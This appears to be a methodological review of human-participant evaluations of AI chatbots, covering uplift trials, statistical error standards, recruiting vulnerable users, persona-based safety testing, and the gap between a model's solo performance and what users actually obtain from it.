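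Researchers can try to keep the control group from using AI by lending participants locked-down laptops, blocking AI sites on the network, monitoring what people use, or scheduling the two groups at different times. Some let participants admit at the end that they used AI, without losing their pay. Researchers can also pay bonuses for success to imitate the determination of a real attacker, but bonuses give the control group a reason to cheat.

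Under the guidelines, the main analysis keeps everyone in the group to which they were randomly assigned, whether or not they used AI. Some of the practitioners proposed dropping control participants who cheated, but these may be the most resourceful people in the group, and removing them would make the group look weaker and the uplift larger. A second analysis can then estimate the effect of actual use. In the example, 90% of the treatment group and 20% of the control group used AI, a difference of 70 percentage points, so dividing the measured effect of 3.5 points by 0.7 gives the true effect of 5 points. This correction assumes that the chatbots used secretly work as well as the official one and that assignment affects results only through use, so it can't replace preventing AI use in the control group.

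### Models that change and users who improve

A developer can update a chatbot during a trial without telling anyone, whereas a drug stays the same throughout. Of the nine difficulties that Paskov and colleagues describe, this is the only one they rate as native to systems built on language models. One interviewee, while preparing a cybersecurity study, noticed that a model had started refusing far more requests even though its name hadn't changed, and the team could no longer get the earlier version.

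If an update to the model reaches all participants at once, the comparison between groups remains fair, but it measures the effect of a mixture of two versions. If the update reaches some participants earlier than others, people in the same group have received different treatments. Researchers can ask the developer to keep the version unchanged for the length of the study. They can also send the same test prompts every day to detect unannounced changes, and enrol both groups at the same time so that a change doesn't fall mostly on one of them.

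Users also vary in how well they use chatbots. Someone who has never used one may gain little from it at first, but might do much better after six months of practice. Participants often don't realise, for example, that they can upload a photograph of a failed experiment and ask what went wrong. Others rely on the chatbot so heavily that they forget they can still search the web.

Training participants before the study reduces these differences, and most of the practitioners McCaslin and colleagues interviewed favoured it for studies of the most a model could enable people to do. Both groups should receive the training, because lessons in prompting may also teach participants about the task itself. Training also changes what the study measures. Results from untrained participants show what people get from the model now, while results from trained participants are a rough guide to what people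 may get in a few years, when a released model could still be in use. A developer deciding whether to release a model has more need of the estimate of future use, but studies often measure present use instead. If researchers record each person's experience with AI before assigning them to groups, they can balance the groups on it.

### Which mistake to guard against

Analysts can find an effect in almost any study if they look at enough outcomes. A team that tests 12 outcomes in each of 4 subgroups makes 48 comparisons. If the AI did nothing and the tests were independent, the chance of at least one false finding at the 5% level would be 91%. Researchers usually guard against this by publicly registering the main outcome and the analysis before collecting data. For studies whose methods are dangerous to publish, Vaccaro and colleagues want national AI safety institutes to keep a confidential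 register.

The two sets of recommendations differ on error rates. *Principles and Guidelines* sets a significance level of 0.005 for new causal claims, instead of the usual 0.05, because the field is young, researchers have many choices to make in their analyses, and an early false finding could mislead those who build on it. It allows a looser level for direct replications and for preregistered studies with more than 1,000 people per group. Vaccaro and colleagues worry more about overlooking a model that helps someone cause a catastrophe, so they keep the level at 0.05 and want power of at least 95%. They also warn that strict corrections for multiple testing can hide real risks, and ask researchers to report results with and without the corrections.

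The table gives the sample needed to detect the rise from 5% to 10% under each standard.

| Significance level | Power | People per group |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 80% | 432 |
| 0.05 | 95% | 715 |
| 0.005 | 80% | 733 |
| 0.005 | 95% | 1,091 |

Vaccaro and colleagues' standard (a 0.05 significance level with 95% power) and the stricter level at ordinary power (0.005 with 80%) need almost the same number of participants, so the choice between them depends on which mistakes researchers would rather accept. If the AI doubled the success rate in ten of 100 such studies and had no effect in the rest, researchers using the first standard would, on average, miss 0.5 real effects and raise 4.5 false alarms. With the second, they would miss two real effects and raise 0.45 false alarms.

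The stricter 0.005 significance level suits published claims about what AI does to people's work or learning, where others will build on the finding and can wait for a second study. High power suits a decision about safeguards before release, because a false alarm leads to a delay or an unnecessary filter, while a miss may be irreversible. Applying the 0.005 level to a safety study planned in the ordinary way, with 432 people per group, would be a serious mistake, because the study would miss a real doubling half the time. A team that can recruit about 1,090 people per group can use the stricter level and still have high power.

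The smallest effect a study is designed to detect can matter more than either error rate. Vaccaro and colleagues give *U* ≥ 5 as an example of an effect large enough to be a safety concern. Detecting a rise from 5% to 25% with 95% power takes only about 77 people per group, but a study of that size would have about a 20% chance of detecting a doubling to 10%. Researchers should first decide whether a doubling is tolerable, which depends on how many people might attempt the real task and how much damage each could do.

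*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025) rejects this way of planning. After trying out a laboratory protocol on volunteers, the researchers concluded that statistical power and formal hypothesis tests make no sense for uplift studies. They argue that nobody currently uses these studies to make a single go-or-no-go decision, so a detailed description of how people work with the AI is more useful than a yes-or-no result. This is good advice for a pilot, and the 33 guidelines also recommend interviews and chat logs, which can show why an effect occurred. The argument is less persuasive for a developer whose safety policy contains capability thresholds, because deciding whether a model has crossed one is close to a go-or-no-go decision. A description of a few volunteers also can't show how often the behaviour it describes occurs.

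### Reporting the result

A reader needs enough detail to fill in every part of the template sentence. System cards often give too little. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that it is hard to tell from a system card whether participants had a day or a week, or whether they sat a multiple-choice exam or planned something at length. McCaslin and colleagues recommend stating how the researchers recruited participants, what training and prior AI experience participants had, which models they used, whether the safeguards were on, and what the researchers did about cheating. *Principles and Guidelines* requires the report to disclose when AI companies paid for the study or supplied the model.

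Of the 16 studies discussed in the interviews, three were unlikely ever to be published, for commercial or security reasons. Even when some details are too dangerous to publish, researchers can publish the study's design and the size of the effect, and show those details only to reviewers with clearance.

A published result should also state which routes to the goal the study covered. Researchers have to narrow the task to make it measurable, and a chatbot that doesn't help novices exploit one kind of security flaw may still help them exploit another. The result also may not hold for later models. Researchers can rerun a benchmark on a new release in an afternoon, but a trial needs new participants, who will have had more practice with AI than the last group. If they do better, the cause could be the new model or their extra practice. Researchers can separate the two effects by giving some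 of the new participants the old model, if the developer still offers it.

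## Choosing participants and including people at greater risk

Random assignment makes the groups in a study comparable with each other, but it doesn't make them resemble the people who will use the system. The template for stating a result begins "among these people", so researchers should define those people, the target population, before recruiting. "Chatbot users" is too vague, because it could mean every adult with a phone, everyone who opened ChatGPT last week, or fifteen-year-olds who ask it about dieting. Such groups also change over time. The online magazine DESIblitz, describing a study of internal ChatGPT data, reports that around 80% of weekly users had typically masculine first names in the months after the chatbot's release, but typically feminine names were more common by June 2025.

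When a sample differs from the target population in some trait, the average effect it gives is wrong only if the effect depends on that trait. Suppose a chatbot raises test scores by 10 points for graduates and 2 points for everyone else. In a population with 40% graduates, the average effect is 5.2 points, but a sample with 60% graduates will show 6.8. If the chatbot helped both groups equally, the extra graduates wouldn't matter. Researchers therefore need to ask which traits could change the effect of an AI system. Age, language, education, health and experience with AI are likely candidates.

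### How online panels differ from the public

Many user studies recruit through Prolific, a website where people take part in research for pay, or through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. The pools are large. *AI-Assisted Submissions in Online Research Are Rare and Highly Concentrated* (2026) gives 101,954 active Prolific workers in the United States and 53,504 in the United Kingdom. But the people who answered that study's survey were disproportionately experienced, with too few workers who had completed under 100 earlier tasks.

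Participants also tend to be young, even when researchers set quotas for age. *Human Trust in AI Search* (2025) recruited nearly 5,000 Prolific participants to match the US population on age, gender and ethnicity, but still had too few people over 65 because the platform struggled to find them. *Association between mental health symptoms and behavioral performance* suggests that older people who do sign up for Mechanical Turk may be more technically skilled than others their age.

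*Who Controls the Conversation?* (2026) recruited 109 participants from 19 countries through Prolific, but 56% came from the United Kingdom or the United States, and all had to be fluent in English. *SCOOTER* (2025) also required fluent English, and most of its participants spoke Germanic, Romance or Slavic languages. Studies with samples like these can't show, for example, what happens when someone asks a chatbot for medical advice in Bengali.

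Researchers can easily overlook participants' education because the usual quotas don't include it. The sample in *AI Chatbots or Human Therapists?* (2025) approximated the US population on age, gender and race, yet about 60% of its 651 participants had a bachelor's or master's degree.

Experience with AI may be the biggest difference between online panels and the general public. In *Thoughtful, Confused, or Untrustworthy* (2025), whose participants came mostly from Prolific, 91% had used an AI writing assistant. In early 2025, two-thirds of American adults had never used ChatGPT, according to Pew Research Center's *34% of U.S. adults have used ChatGPT*. Adoption has grown since, and the two questions differ, but their wording can hardly explain such a large gap. Panels also differ from one another. EMI Research Solutions found that ChatGPT use ranged from 31% in one commercial panel to 69%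 in another, although the company sells blended samples and so has an interest in finding such gaps.

For mental health, the bias may be in the opposite direction. *Temporal Dynamics of Social Anxiety and Depressive Symptoms* notes that Mechanical Turk participants report more of both conditions than other nonclinical samples do. Some of this reported distress probably comes from careless answering. An earlier study cited in *Effects of Excluding Those Who Report Having “Syndomitis” or “Chekalism”* found that including inattentive respondents raised the estimated rate of depression by about 50%. Researchers usually drop anyone who fails an attention check, but a person in severe distress may fail one because of that distress, so this can also exclude people who are ill.

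### Quotas, oversampling and separate studies

The best protection against these biases is to recruit at random from the whole population. Pew Research Center draws its panel from a random sample of home addresses, which gives nearly every American adult a chance of selection. This is slow and expensive, and many people decline. In Pew Research Center (2023), a survey about chatbots, 86% of the panel members approached took part, but the response rate was only 3% after counting everyone who had refused to join the panel or had left it.

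Quota sampling is cheaper. Researchers set a target number for each group, such as an age group or gender, then accept volunteers until each quota is full. The sample then matches the population on those traits but may differ on others. Researchers can also correct a sample after collecting the data. Rethink Priorities' *Estimating the usage and utility of LLMs in the US general public* used a statistical model to estimate answers for many small demographic groups from 1,370 online respondents, then combined the estimates in proportion to each group's share of the population. This kind of correction is reliable only if, within each group, people who join online surveys resemble people who don't.

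If a small group matters, researchers can oversample it, which means recruiting more of its members than its share of the population and giving each of them less weight in the overall average. Pew did this with Hispanic, Black and Asian men. For a fixed sample size, this makes estimates about everyone else less precise. Suppose 5% of users are vulnerable in some way. A random sample of 1,000 will include about 50 of them, enough to estimate a percentage in that group to within 14 points either way. If half the sample is vulnerable, the margin for the group shrinks to 4.4 points, while the margin for the whole population grows from 3.1 points to 4.2. This trade-off is usually worthwhile for a safety study.

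Oversampling a group works only if researchers can find its members. For survivors of domestic abuse or people with a history of psychosis, a separate study is often more realistic. The team can recruit through clinics or charities, adapt the questions and have trained staff present. But recruiting this way will mainly reach people who already have help, and their results may be better than those of people who have only the chatbot. Without a comparison group from the general public, the study also can't show whether the system affects these participants differently from other people.

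### Judging the same advice for different users

An easier way to include vulnerable users in an evaluation is to describe them. In *Safe for Whom?*, Kempermann, Raveenthiran and colleagues (2025) tested how much a safety score changes when the judge knows who asked the question. They took posts from Reddit forums on health and personal finance and had a language model turn them into general questions, such as how to decide between paying off debt and investing. They kept six questions for each of eight themes and put them to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro.

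To create the users, the researchers recruited people on Prolific who had a postgraduate degree and said they had worked in healthcare or financial advising. They invented clients of low, medium and high vulnerability, filling in 14 details for each, such as income, debt, health and family situation. Highly vulnerable clients had several problems that made one another worse. The researchers kept three profiles for each vulnerability level and theme, or 72 in all.

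Another language model, OpenAI's o3, acted as the judge and rated each answer from 1 (highly dangerous) to 7 (exceptionally safe). It rated each answer once for a generic user and again with a user's profile provided. The tested models were not given the profiles in this first experiment, so the judge rated the same text both times.

| User's vulnerability | Score without the profile | Score with the profile |
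|---|---|---|
| Low | 5 | 5 to 6 |
| Medium, financial advice | about 5 | about the same |
| Medium, health advice | 5 | 4 |
| High | 5 | 3 |

Because real users may tell a chatbot about themselves, the second experiment added one, three or five details from the profile to each question. In one version, professionals chose the details most relevant to safe advice. In the other, the details were those that regular users of language models (100 for each theme) said they would be most likely to mention. The choice made no significant difference, partly because the two lists overlapped heavily. With added details, scores for highly vulnerable users rose from 3 to almost 4, but judgements made with and without the full profile still differed by about one point.

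The sizes of these gaps are doubtful. When o3 judged with a profile, its instructions allowed it to score one point lower for highly vulnerable users and one point higher for users with strong resources. The other instructions had no such rule. This rule could explain up to half of the two-point drop and all of the gap that remained after users disclosed more. Kempermann and colleagues also acknowledge that they did not check o3's ratings against those of human experts.

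The experiments show that "safe" in an ordinary benchmark means safe for some unstated average person. But the profiles were constructed and nobody acted on the advice, so the study measured judged risk rather than actual harm. A real person with heavy debts might ignore the chatbot or ask a sister instead, and we can't learn from profiles how often that happens.

### Why ordinary studies miss rare vulnerability

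Some vulnerable groups are so small that a study of ordinary users will rarely include them. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimated that around 0.07% of ChatGPT users in a given week showed possible signs of psychosis or mania. It also estimated that about 0.15% had conversations with explicit indicators of suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. These estimates overlap.

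If a share *p* of users belongs to a group, the chance that a random sample of *n* people includes at least one of them is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

If *p* is 0.0007, this chance reaches 95% only when *n* is about 4,280. A trial with 110 participants, the median in the interviews by Paskov and colleagues, would have a 7% chance of including anyone in the group, and one such participant would prove nothing. Even if researchers enrolled every active Prolific worker in the United States, and those workers resembled ChatGPT's users, the expected number in the group would be only about 71.

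ChatGPT had roughly 800 million weekly users at the time, so that 0.07% is about 560,000 people a week, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI tightens ChatGPT safeguards for mental health conversations*. An average effect across all users would not reveal harm to this group. If a chatbot made half of them seriously worse and affected nobody else, the share of harmed users in the whole population would rise by 0.035 percentage points, far too little for any ordinary trial to detect.

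The 0.07% estimate is uncertain. OpenAI called it an initial analysis and warned that detecting such rare cases means tolerating false positives. If 300 of a million users are in crisis, a detector that catches 80% of them and wrongly flags 0.05% of everyone else will flag 240 people correctly and about 500 wrongly. The reported rate will then be about 0.07%, more than twice the true rate of 0.03%. The estimate can also be too low, because some people in crisis never mention it to a chatbot. And since the figure covers a single week, the share of users who show such signs at some point in a year could be much higher.

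### Testing without the people at risk

Researchers can study how a product treats a rare or protected group by posing as its members. The American non-profit Common Sense Media did this for *ChatGPT for Teens*, which assessed a set of protections for users aged 13 to 17 that OpenAI launched on 18 August 2026. Testers posed as teenagers and entered more than 4,000 prompts, about half before the launch and half after it.

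The mental-health part of the test had 390 different prompts. Three child and adolescent psychiatrists decided in advance that 201 of them called for a crisis resource, such as a hotline or a referral to a doctor. The table shows how ChatGPT responded to those 201 prompts on accounts registered to 13-year-olds.

| The response included | Before launch | After launch |
|---|---|---|
| A crisis hotline | 33% | 23% |
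| A specific medical or mental-health professional | 68% | 58% |
| Any crisis resource | 77% | 74% |
| Encouragement to talk to a trusted adult | 87% | 94% |
| Urgent language, such as "right now" | 88% | 78% |

Common Sense Media rated the product an "Unacceptable Risk" for everyone under 18, partly because it missed more than a quarter of the warranted referrals. It made 74% of them, compared with 77% before the launch, a difference of about six responses. Hotline referrals fell by more overall, but the change varied by topic. They fell from 63% to 3% in answers about depression and rose from 4% to 58% in answers about substance use. Common Sense Media acknowledges that OpenAI may have changed the underlying model between the two rounds of testing, so the new teen settings may not have caused these changes.

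Testers also opened more than a dozen new accounts, linked each to a parent's account and discussed suicide, self-harm or disordered eating for up to an hour. No parent received an alert. OpenAI replied that accounts must be linked for about three hours before alerts can work. Some test accounts had been linked for less time and others for longer, and Common Sense Media stood by its interpretation. Only the accounts linked for longer support its claim that the system misses an explicit first disclosure.

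No teenagers took part, so the tests didn't measure outcomes for them. The tests show what a teenager's account might display, so they belong in the capability layer even though people typed the prompts. A fourteen-year-old might scroll past a hotline number, or might confide in her mother after reading an answer that the psychiatrists would have failed. Still, testers could ask for help with a suicide plan without endangering a child, and they found faults in a product already on sale.

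*HelpBench* (Meiklejohn, Consolvo and colleagues, 2026) has 450 questions about digital privacy, safety and security, adapted from Reddit posts by people seeking help and reworded to protect the people who wrote them. Experts wrote a separate marking scheme for each question, and a language model used it to grade 40,500 answers from 18 models. The average score was 82%, but 14% of answers scored below 65%.

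The worst failures concerned abuse and stalking. When asked how to remove spyware from a phone, most models gave technical steps without warning that removing it suddenly can provoke an abuser to violence. One suggested that a person hiding from an abuser visit a shop in disguise, because abusers "rarely go to stores midday". Yet questions about harassment, the topic that includes stalking, also averaged 82%. The average can be high despite such answers partly because a single criterion is worth at most five points. If a question were marked out of 30, an answer that omitted only a vital five-point warning would score 83%.

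*HelpBench* is better than invented personas at capturing how people describe their problems, although it covers only English and single questions. Common Sense Media's tests are better at following a conversation as it gets worse, and they examine the finished product with its alerts and settings. Neither involved survivors or teenagers as participants. Meiklejohn and colleagues accept that experts and ordinary users may disagree about which advice is helpful, and only a study with users could settle this.

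### The ethics of leaving people out

Researchers have good reasons to exclude vulnerable people from experiments. A chatbot might reinforce a delusion or help someone hide an eating disorder, and a person in a manic episode may be unable to give meaningful consent. Teenagers usually need a parent's permission, which in practice excludes those who are hiding abuse by that parent. But exclusion protects people only during the study. Once the product is released, they can use it without supervision, and the study won't have shown how it affects them. Medicine has the same problem, because drug trials have often excluded pregnant women, who then take the drugs with little evidence about their effects during pregnancy.

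Excluding people at greater risk can also make a study's estimate badly wrong. In the earlier example of a million users asking about medicines, a study that screened out the small high-risk group would predict that 100 people act on dangerous advice, when the true figure is 4,600.

The case for including vulnerable people is strongest when they already use the system, because researchers then don't have to introduce anyone to a risky product. They can randomly assign existing users to the current version or to one with extra protections, so that no participant is worse off than before. Clinicians can screen the participants, read the conversations as they happen and intervene. This supervision changes both the risk and the result. Most users have no clinician watching, so a reassuring finding from a supervised trial should count for less than an alarming one.

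A trial of this kind also needs stopping rules, written before it starts. Some apply to one person, such as withdrawing anyone whose symptoms worsen by a set amount, and others apply to the whole trial. Suppose that 50 people use the chatbot, that 1% would normally have a crisis during the study, and that the team will stop the trial if three people have one. If the chatbot is harmless, the chance of stopping needlessly is only 1.4%. If it raises the crisis rate to 10%, the chance of stopping is 89%. But if it raises the rate to 3%, the chance is only 19%, so completing the trial would not show that the chatbot is safe.

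Researchers can avoid experimental exposure by using observational data. They can ask users to donate their conversations, and Kempermann and colleagues point out that European law could give approved researchers access to individual records if regulators designated ChatGPT a very large search engine. Only records on this scale will include many people from a group that makes up 0.07% of users. But these records show only what people typed and not what happened to them afterwards, and people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis may already have been getting worse.

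Advisory panels can improve any of these designs. More than 170 clinicians helped OpenAI by writing ideal answers and rating responses. They agreed on whether a response was acceptable only 71% to 77% of the time, and two people rating at random would agree half the time, so researchers should report disagreements as well as a panel's verdict. Panels should also include people who have lived through the problem. A survivor of stalking may notice that a piece of advice would alert the stalker, and can say so before anyone in danger has to test it. Tests with personas or simulated clients can also expose failures before anyone in danger has to take part. *MHSafeEval* (Lee, Achananuparp and colleagues, 2026) uses simulated clients in place of patients. Developers can fix the failures these methods expose, then ask vulnerable people to take part in a supervised study of the safer version.

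## Measuring how much of a model's ability users obtain

A study with participants can show how much of a model's potential capability becomes realised capability. Researchers give the same tasks to the model alone and to people using it, then score both sets of answers in the same way. They keep the model and its settings fixed, so the only difference is whether a person is using the model. Dividing the users' score by the model's solo score gives the share of potential capability that users reached. When the model scores higher than unaided people, this share equals the synergy ratio *S*.

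### The Oxford medical trial

*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) made this comparison with 1,298 UK adults. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios about illnesses people might face at home. They revised each one until they agreed on the right course of action, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors, who did not know the intended answers, listed the conditions each scenario might indicate, and the researchers merged these lists into an answer key.

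The researchers randomly assigned each participant to one of four groups. One group used GPT-4o, one used Llama 3, and one used Command R+, a chatbot that searches the internet before it answers. The control group could use any method they would normally use at home, and most chose a search engine or went straight to a trusted website, usually the National Health Service's. Participants picked a course of action and named the medical conditions behind their choice. The researchers collected 600 responses from each group.

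To test the models alone, the researchers gave them the full text of each scenario and asked the same two questions. On average, the models named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right course of action in 56.3%. People using these models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right course of action in less than 44.2%. Users therefore reached at most 36% of the models' own score for conditions and at most 79% for the course of action.

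The 79% is a share of a mediocre score, and the control group chose the right course of action about as often without a chatbot. For conditions, the control group did better than the chatbot users, with 1.76 times their odds of naming a relevant one. No chatbot group exceeded 34.5%, so the control group's success rate was at most 48%, or about half of the models' solo score. A high share can therefore consist mostly of what people already knew or could look up.

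A second measure removes this baseline. With H, AI and HAI again standing for the scores of people alone, the model alone and people with the model, the share of the available gain that users obtained is

*G* = (HAI − H) / (AI − H).

In the Oxford trial, *G* was about zero for the course of action and negative for conditions. The measure makes sense only when the model alone outperforms people alone, because otherwise there is no gain to obtain.

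The scoring may also exaggerate the gap in identifying conditions. An answer counted as correct if any condition in it matched the key, and wrong guesses weren't penalized, so longer lists had an advantage. Participants named only 1.33 conditions on average. If the models named more when tested alone, part of their lead came from longer lists rather than better judgement. Limiting participants and models to the same number of conditions would make the comparison fairer. The course-of-action question doesn't have this problem because it allowed only one answer.

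### Where the ability was lost

The transcripts show how often each model mentioned a relevant condition at some point while talking to a participant.

| Model | Named a relevant condition when tested alone | Mentioned one in conversation | Chose the right course of action when tested alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 94.7% | 65.7% | 64.7% |
| Llama 3 | 99.2% | 67.0% | 48.8% |
| Command R+ | 90.8% | 73.2% | 55.5% |

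On average, the models suggested a right condition in 68.6% of conversations, about 26 percentage points below their average when working alone. Users' final answers were right less often still, by at least another 34 points. The model that scored lowest on conditions when working alone did best in conversation, although the margins of error overlap.

Part of the first loss came from what people typed. Bean and colleagues read 30 transcripts and found that 16 participants began with only part of the necessary information. Seven of these added symptoms later, sometimes in response to the model's questions. Others asked narrow questions, such as whether stress could be the cause, which limited how useful the model's replies could be. One participant seems to have held back information on purpose, to check the chatbot's suggestions against it.

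The models also made mistakes. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One received the correct advice to seek emergency care, but the other was told to lie down in a dark room. In two transcripts, a model first gave a correct answer, then added wrong ones as the participant supplied more detail.

The second loss arose because participants had to choose among good and bad suggestions. The chatbots suggested an average of 2.21 conditions per conversation, of which only 34.0% were correct. Of the conditions in participants' final answers, 38.7% were correct, so participants did barely better than if they had picked from the chatbot's suggestions at random. One possible reason is that laypeople have trouble judging the quality of medical answers. In a small experiment in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* (2026),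 five physicians saw clear differences in quality between answers from ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, while ten laypeople rated all three about equally well. If people can't tell a good answer from one that is only plausible, showing them more correct suggestions will have limited benefit.

### Benchmark questions turned into conversations

Medicine might be an unusually hard subject for this kind of exchange. *ChatBench* (Chang, Anderson and Hofman, 2025) made a similar comparison using 396 questions from MMLU, a widely used multiple-choice benchmark. In the main study, 650 people recruited on Prolific each answered some questions alone and others with GPT-4o or the much smaller Llama-3.1-8b. They received ten cents for each correct answer and could talk to the chatbot however they liked.

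The table shows results for people who went straight to the chatbot, and the two shares calculated from those results. Chang and colleagues measured the solo scores by giving the model the full question and having it answer in free text.

| Model and subject | People alone | People with the model | Model alone | Share of solo score | Share of available gain, *G* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, elementary maths | 78% | 92% | 99% | 93% | 67% |
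| GPT-4o, high-school maths | 41% | 70% | 85% | 82% | 66% |
| GPT-4o, college maths | 28% | 52% | 73% | 71% | 53% |
| GPT-4o, physics | 55% | 84% | 97% | 87% | 69% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, physics | 46% | 67% | 62% | 108% | 131% |
| Llama-3.1-8b, moral scenarios | 79% | 72% | 49% | 147% | – |

For elementary maths, users obtained nearly all of GPT-4o's ability by the first measure and two-thirds of the available gain by the second. The last row has the highest share, even though people scored lower with the chatbot than without it (a difference that could be due to chance). The model was so weak at these questions that even someone who ignored it would have appeared to be using it expertly.

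The format of the solo test can distort these shares. Many benchmarks make a model reply with a single letter, without working through the problem first. Under that rule, GPT-4o got only 74% of the elementary maths questions right, even with worked examples to follow. Measured against that score, users would appear to have obtained 124% of its ability instead of 93%. A solo test of potential capability should let the model answer in whatever way produces its best performance.

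The losses in *ChatBench* also occurred at a different stage. Chang and colleagues looked at more than 300 conversations in which the user got the answer wrong, although GPT-4o had answered the same question correctly in all 50 attempts on its own. They used another copy of GPT-4o to label the transcripts. By its labels, the model gave the user the right answer in only 36% of the conversations, and a wrong answer or no clear answer in the rest. Users had often asked a related but different question, or left out a number needed to solve the problem. Recognising the right answer once it appeared was probably easier than in the medical trial, because participants chose from four options.

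Part of this loss came from the study's design, which disabled copying and pasting so that participants had to put each question in their own words. Someone asking about a personal worry has to do that anyway, but a student with homework on the screen can paste the whole problem. The model's solo score is a better guide for that student than the *ChatBench* result.

Users also corrected some of the models' mistakes. On questions that a model almost always got wrong alone but a user got right, the model gave the correct answer in nearly half of the conversations, which suggests that the user's wording helped. In others, the user noticed the error and chose a different option. A model's score when tested alone is therefore not a strict upper limit on what people can do with it.

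### Simulated users as a cheap substitute

Many researchers use simulated users instead of people to save time and money. Bean and colleagues also tried this. They gave GPT-4o each scenario, told it to act as a patient without medical knowledge, and had it consult the same three chatbots, for a total of 300 conversations.

The simulated patients named a relevant condition 60.7% of the time and chose the right course of action 57.3% of the time, well above the human results. They were also far too uniform. In 26 of the 30 combinations of model and scenario, all ten simulated patients chose the right course of action or all ten chose the wrong one. The simulated scores also didn't show which scenarios people would find difficult. For conditions, real scores did not rise with simulated ones, and for the course of action the relationship was weak. Each of these comparisons rests on only ten scenarios,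 so the strength of the relationship is uncertain, but the simulation clearly overestimated how well people would do.

*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (Zhou, Sun and colleagues, 2026) reports a much larger check using τ-bench, a benchmark in which an AI agent serves the customers of an airline and a shop. A language model normally plays the customer. The researchers had 451 people play the customer instead, on the same 165 tasks and with the same agent, and compared them with 31 simulators. The agent succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators.

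Real customers were terse and sometimes rude. They sent short messages 29% of the time, compared with 1% for customers simulated by GPT-4o, and were polite in 15% of messages, compared with 49% for the simulated ones. The simulated customers also tended to give names and order numbers at the start, whereas a real person might say only that they need help with a return. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) also lists excessive helpfulness and early disclosure among the known faults of simulated users.

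*Lost in Simulation* (2026) compared simulated users with people in the United States and found that simulation overstated agents' success on moderately difficult tasks and understated it on the hardest ones. Researchers therefore can't correct for the error by subtracting a fixed amount. In a safety test, an evaluator who assumes that simulated users always exaggerate a model's usefulness could miss help that real people would obtain with a very hard task.

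Making simulators more realistic has been difficult. Zhou and colleagues wrote a new prompt based on their findings and tried it with one simulator on 50 tasks. Some of the simulator's habits became more human, but its overall match with human behavior fell from 70.9 to 64.6 on a scale from 0 to 100. Another approach is to train a model on real users' messages. *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), a survey, describes work by Naous and colleagues in which assistants scored substantially lower with simulators trained this way, and treats the lower scores as more realistic. Zhou and colleagues also saw low success rates with one such simulator, UserLM-8B, but they attribute these to its difficulty in following the instructions for its role. A simulator that forgets its task can lower an agent's score without being realistic.

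*ChatBench* shows more clearly what training a simulator can achieve. Chang and colleagues trained one on conversations about 237 of their questions and tested it on the other 159. They measured the correlation, across questions, between the simulator's accuracy and that of real users, where 1 would be a perfect match.

| Method of predicting users' accuracy | Users of GPT-4o | Users of Llama-3.1-8b |
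|---|---|---|
| The model's solo score | 0.49 | 0.61 |
| Simulated user before training | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Simulated user after training | 0.63 | 0.65 |

Before training, the simulator predicted less accurately than the plain solo score, even though simulating the conversation took extra computation. After training, it predicted better than the solo score, but only slightly better for Llama. It was also trained on data from the same kind of people doing the same kind of task as in the test, so it might do less well on a medical problem.

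Developers of simulated patients often rely on human ratings, which are a weaker check. In *VeriSim* (2026), human evaluators gave the simulated patients an average of 4.05 out of 5 for realism. For *DischargeBench* (2026), two emergency physicians talked to 48 virtual patients and rated things such as whether the patients' language suited their level of education. Such ratings can reveal that a simulated patient talks like a textbook, but they don't show that a chatbot that succeeds with simulated patients will succeed with real ones. *SimulatorArena* (2025) tests this more directly by comparing outcomes. In its maths tutoring task, it checks whether the simulated student gets the final answer right when the human student did.

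Simulated users are still useful for comparing many versions of a product quickly. Zhou and colleagues suggest running the full set of tasks with simulated users, then having people complete a smaller set that includes easy and hard tasks from each domain. If the human results change the ranking of the agents or the main conclusion, evaluators should not rely on the simulated results.

### Whether better models or interfaces close the gap

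The models in the Oxford trial date from 2024, and current ones are much stronger. Bean and colleagues expect newer models to do better on medical benchmarks but are unsure whether users would benefit or the gap between model and user performance would widen. Nobody appears to have rerun the trial with newer models, so it is unclear whether its results still hold.

Existing evidence suggests that users receive only part of an improvement in the model. *ChatBench* found that GPT-4o beat Llama-3.1-8b by an average of 25 percentage points when the models answered questions without a user. The lead fell to 9 points among people who went straight to the chatbot, and to 5 points among people who first tried each question themselves. Users therefore received between a fifth and just over a third of the improvement. Both models are now old, and a newer one might be better at asking for missing information.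 But a higher solo score is weak evidence of that, because a solo test gives the model all the information at the start.

Users' own knowledge also affects how much they gain from a model. In *Large language models enhance diagnostic reasoning of medical students in rheumatology*, a randomised trial with 68 students, those with a language model diagnosed 77.5% of cases correctly, compared with 32.4% for those without. No model can score above 100%, so the students with a model reached at least 77.5% of its solo score, and *G* was at least two-thirds if the model alone outperformed the unaided students. Medical students know which symptoms to report and can judge whether a suggested disease fits, the two steps where the Oxford participants lost the most. But training does not fully explain such gains, since novices in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) also improved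 with AI, though they scored below the models alone on many tasks.

The interface can make a large difference even when the model stays the same. *SymptomAI* (Breda, Yousif and colleagues, 2026), a Google study, tested this with 13,917 Fitbit users in the United States who described their own symptoms to a chatbot. The study randomly assigned each user to one of five sets of instructions for the chatbot. One set let the user lead the conversation, as ordinary chatbots do. The other four made the chatbot interview the user, either with the standard questions that doctors learn or with questions it chose itself.

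The researchers checked whether the chatbot's first five possible diagnoses included the one the user later reported receiving from a health professional. Only 1,228 users reported a diagnosis. All four interviewing versions were more accurate than the user-led version, by an average of 27.57%. It is unclear from the paper whether this increase is relative or in percentage points. The interviewing versions were right about 75% of the time, so the user-led version was right about 59% of the time in the first case and about 47% in the second. Standard medical questions had no statistically significant advantage over questions the model chose itself.

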